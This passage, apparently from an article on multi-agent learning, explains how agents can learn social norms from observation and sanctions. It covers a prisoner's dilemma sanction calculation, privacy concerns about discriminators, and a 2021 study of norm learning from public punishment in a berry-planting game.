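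Second, they worry that someone could use the discriminator from adversarial self-play against people who behave differently. For example, a discriminator trained on lane positions measures how unusual someone's driving is, not how dangerous, so it might single out a driver who leaves extra room because of poor eyesight as well as one who is drunk.

The researchers acknowledge that such a tool could have good uses, such as detecting fraud. An anchor policy carries the same risk as their method, because it also gives a probability to each action a person takes, and someone could use low probabilities to flag that person. Designers who train either kind of model have a reason to control access to it, or to delete it once training ends.

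### When breaking a norm pays

Observation works less well for norms that people can gain by breaking. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and all the recordings show people cooperating. Observationally augmented self-play will imitate them while the weight on the data is high. Once the weight falls to zero, the simulated players will stop cooperating because each can gain by defecting.

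Sanctions can change this. If defectors are caught with probability q and lose s when caught, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − qs on average. Cooperation is an equilibrium if qs is at least 1. With a one in four chance of being caught, for example, the penalty must be at least 4. If the simulator includes the sanction, observations can help the learner select cooperation, just as they help it select a side of the road.

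However, the agent's designer may not know what the sanctions are, and a well-behaved group seldom uses them. If people break the norm in 1% of interactions and get caught a quarter of the time, 1,000 recorded interactions will contain only two or three punishments, so the agent will rarely see the sanctions that sustain compliance.

In *A Learning Agent that Acquires Social Norms from Public Sanctions in Decentralized Multi-Agent Settings* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues made sanctions the main source of information. In one of their games, players plant and eat berries of different colours. Berries ripen faster when more of the field is a single colour, but players prefer different colours, and planting takes time they could spend eating. Each player can also punish others.

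Every agent sees all the punishments, including those it is not involved in. It uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve of a behaviour, and it receives an extra reward for punishing in line with the group. Shared norms emerged among these agents and, under some conditions, helped them avoid free-riding and coordinate better.

The agents learned what to punish, but the designers gave them the motive to punish as the group does. That motive could sustain a harmful norm, because the classifier learns what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment does any good. The agents in each group were all learning together, so the experiment does not show that a newcomer could learn an established human norm this way.

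Such a newcomer would need records of sanctions as well as actions. Data on vehicle movements may show that a driver braked after someone cut in, but not that he honked or that the other driver later received a fine.
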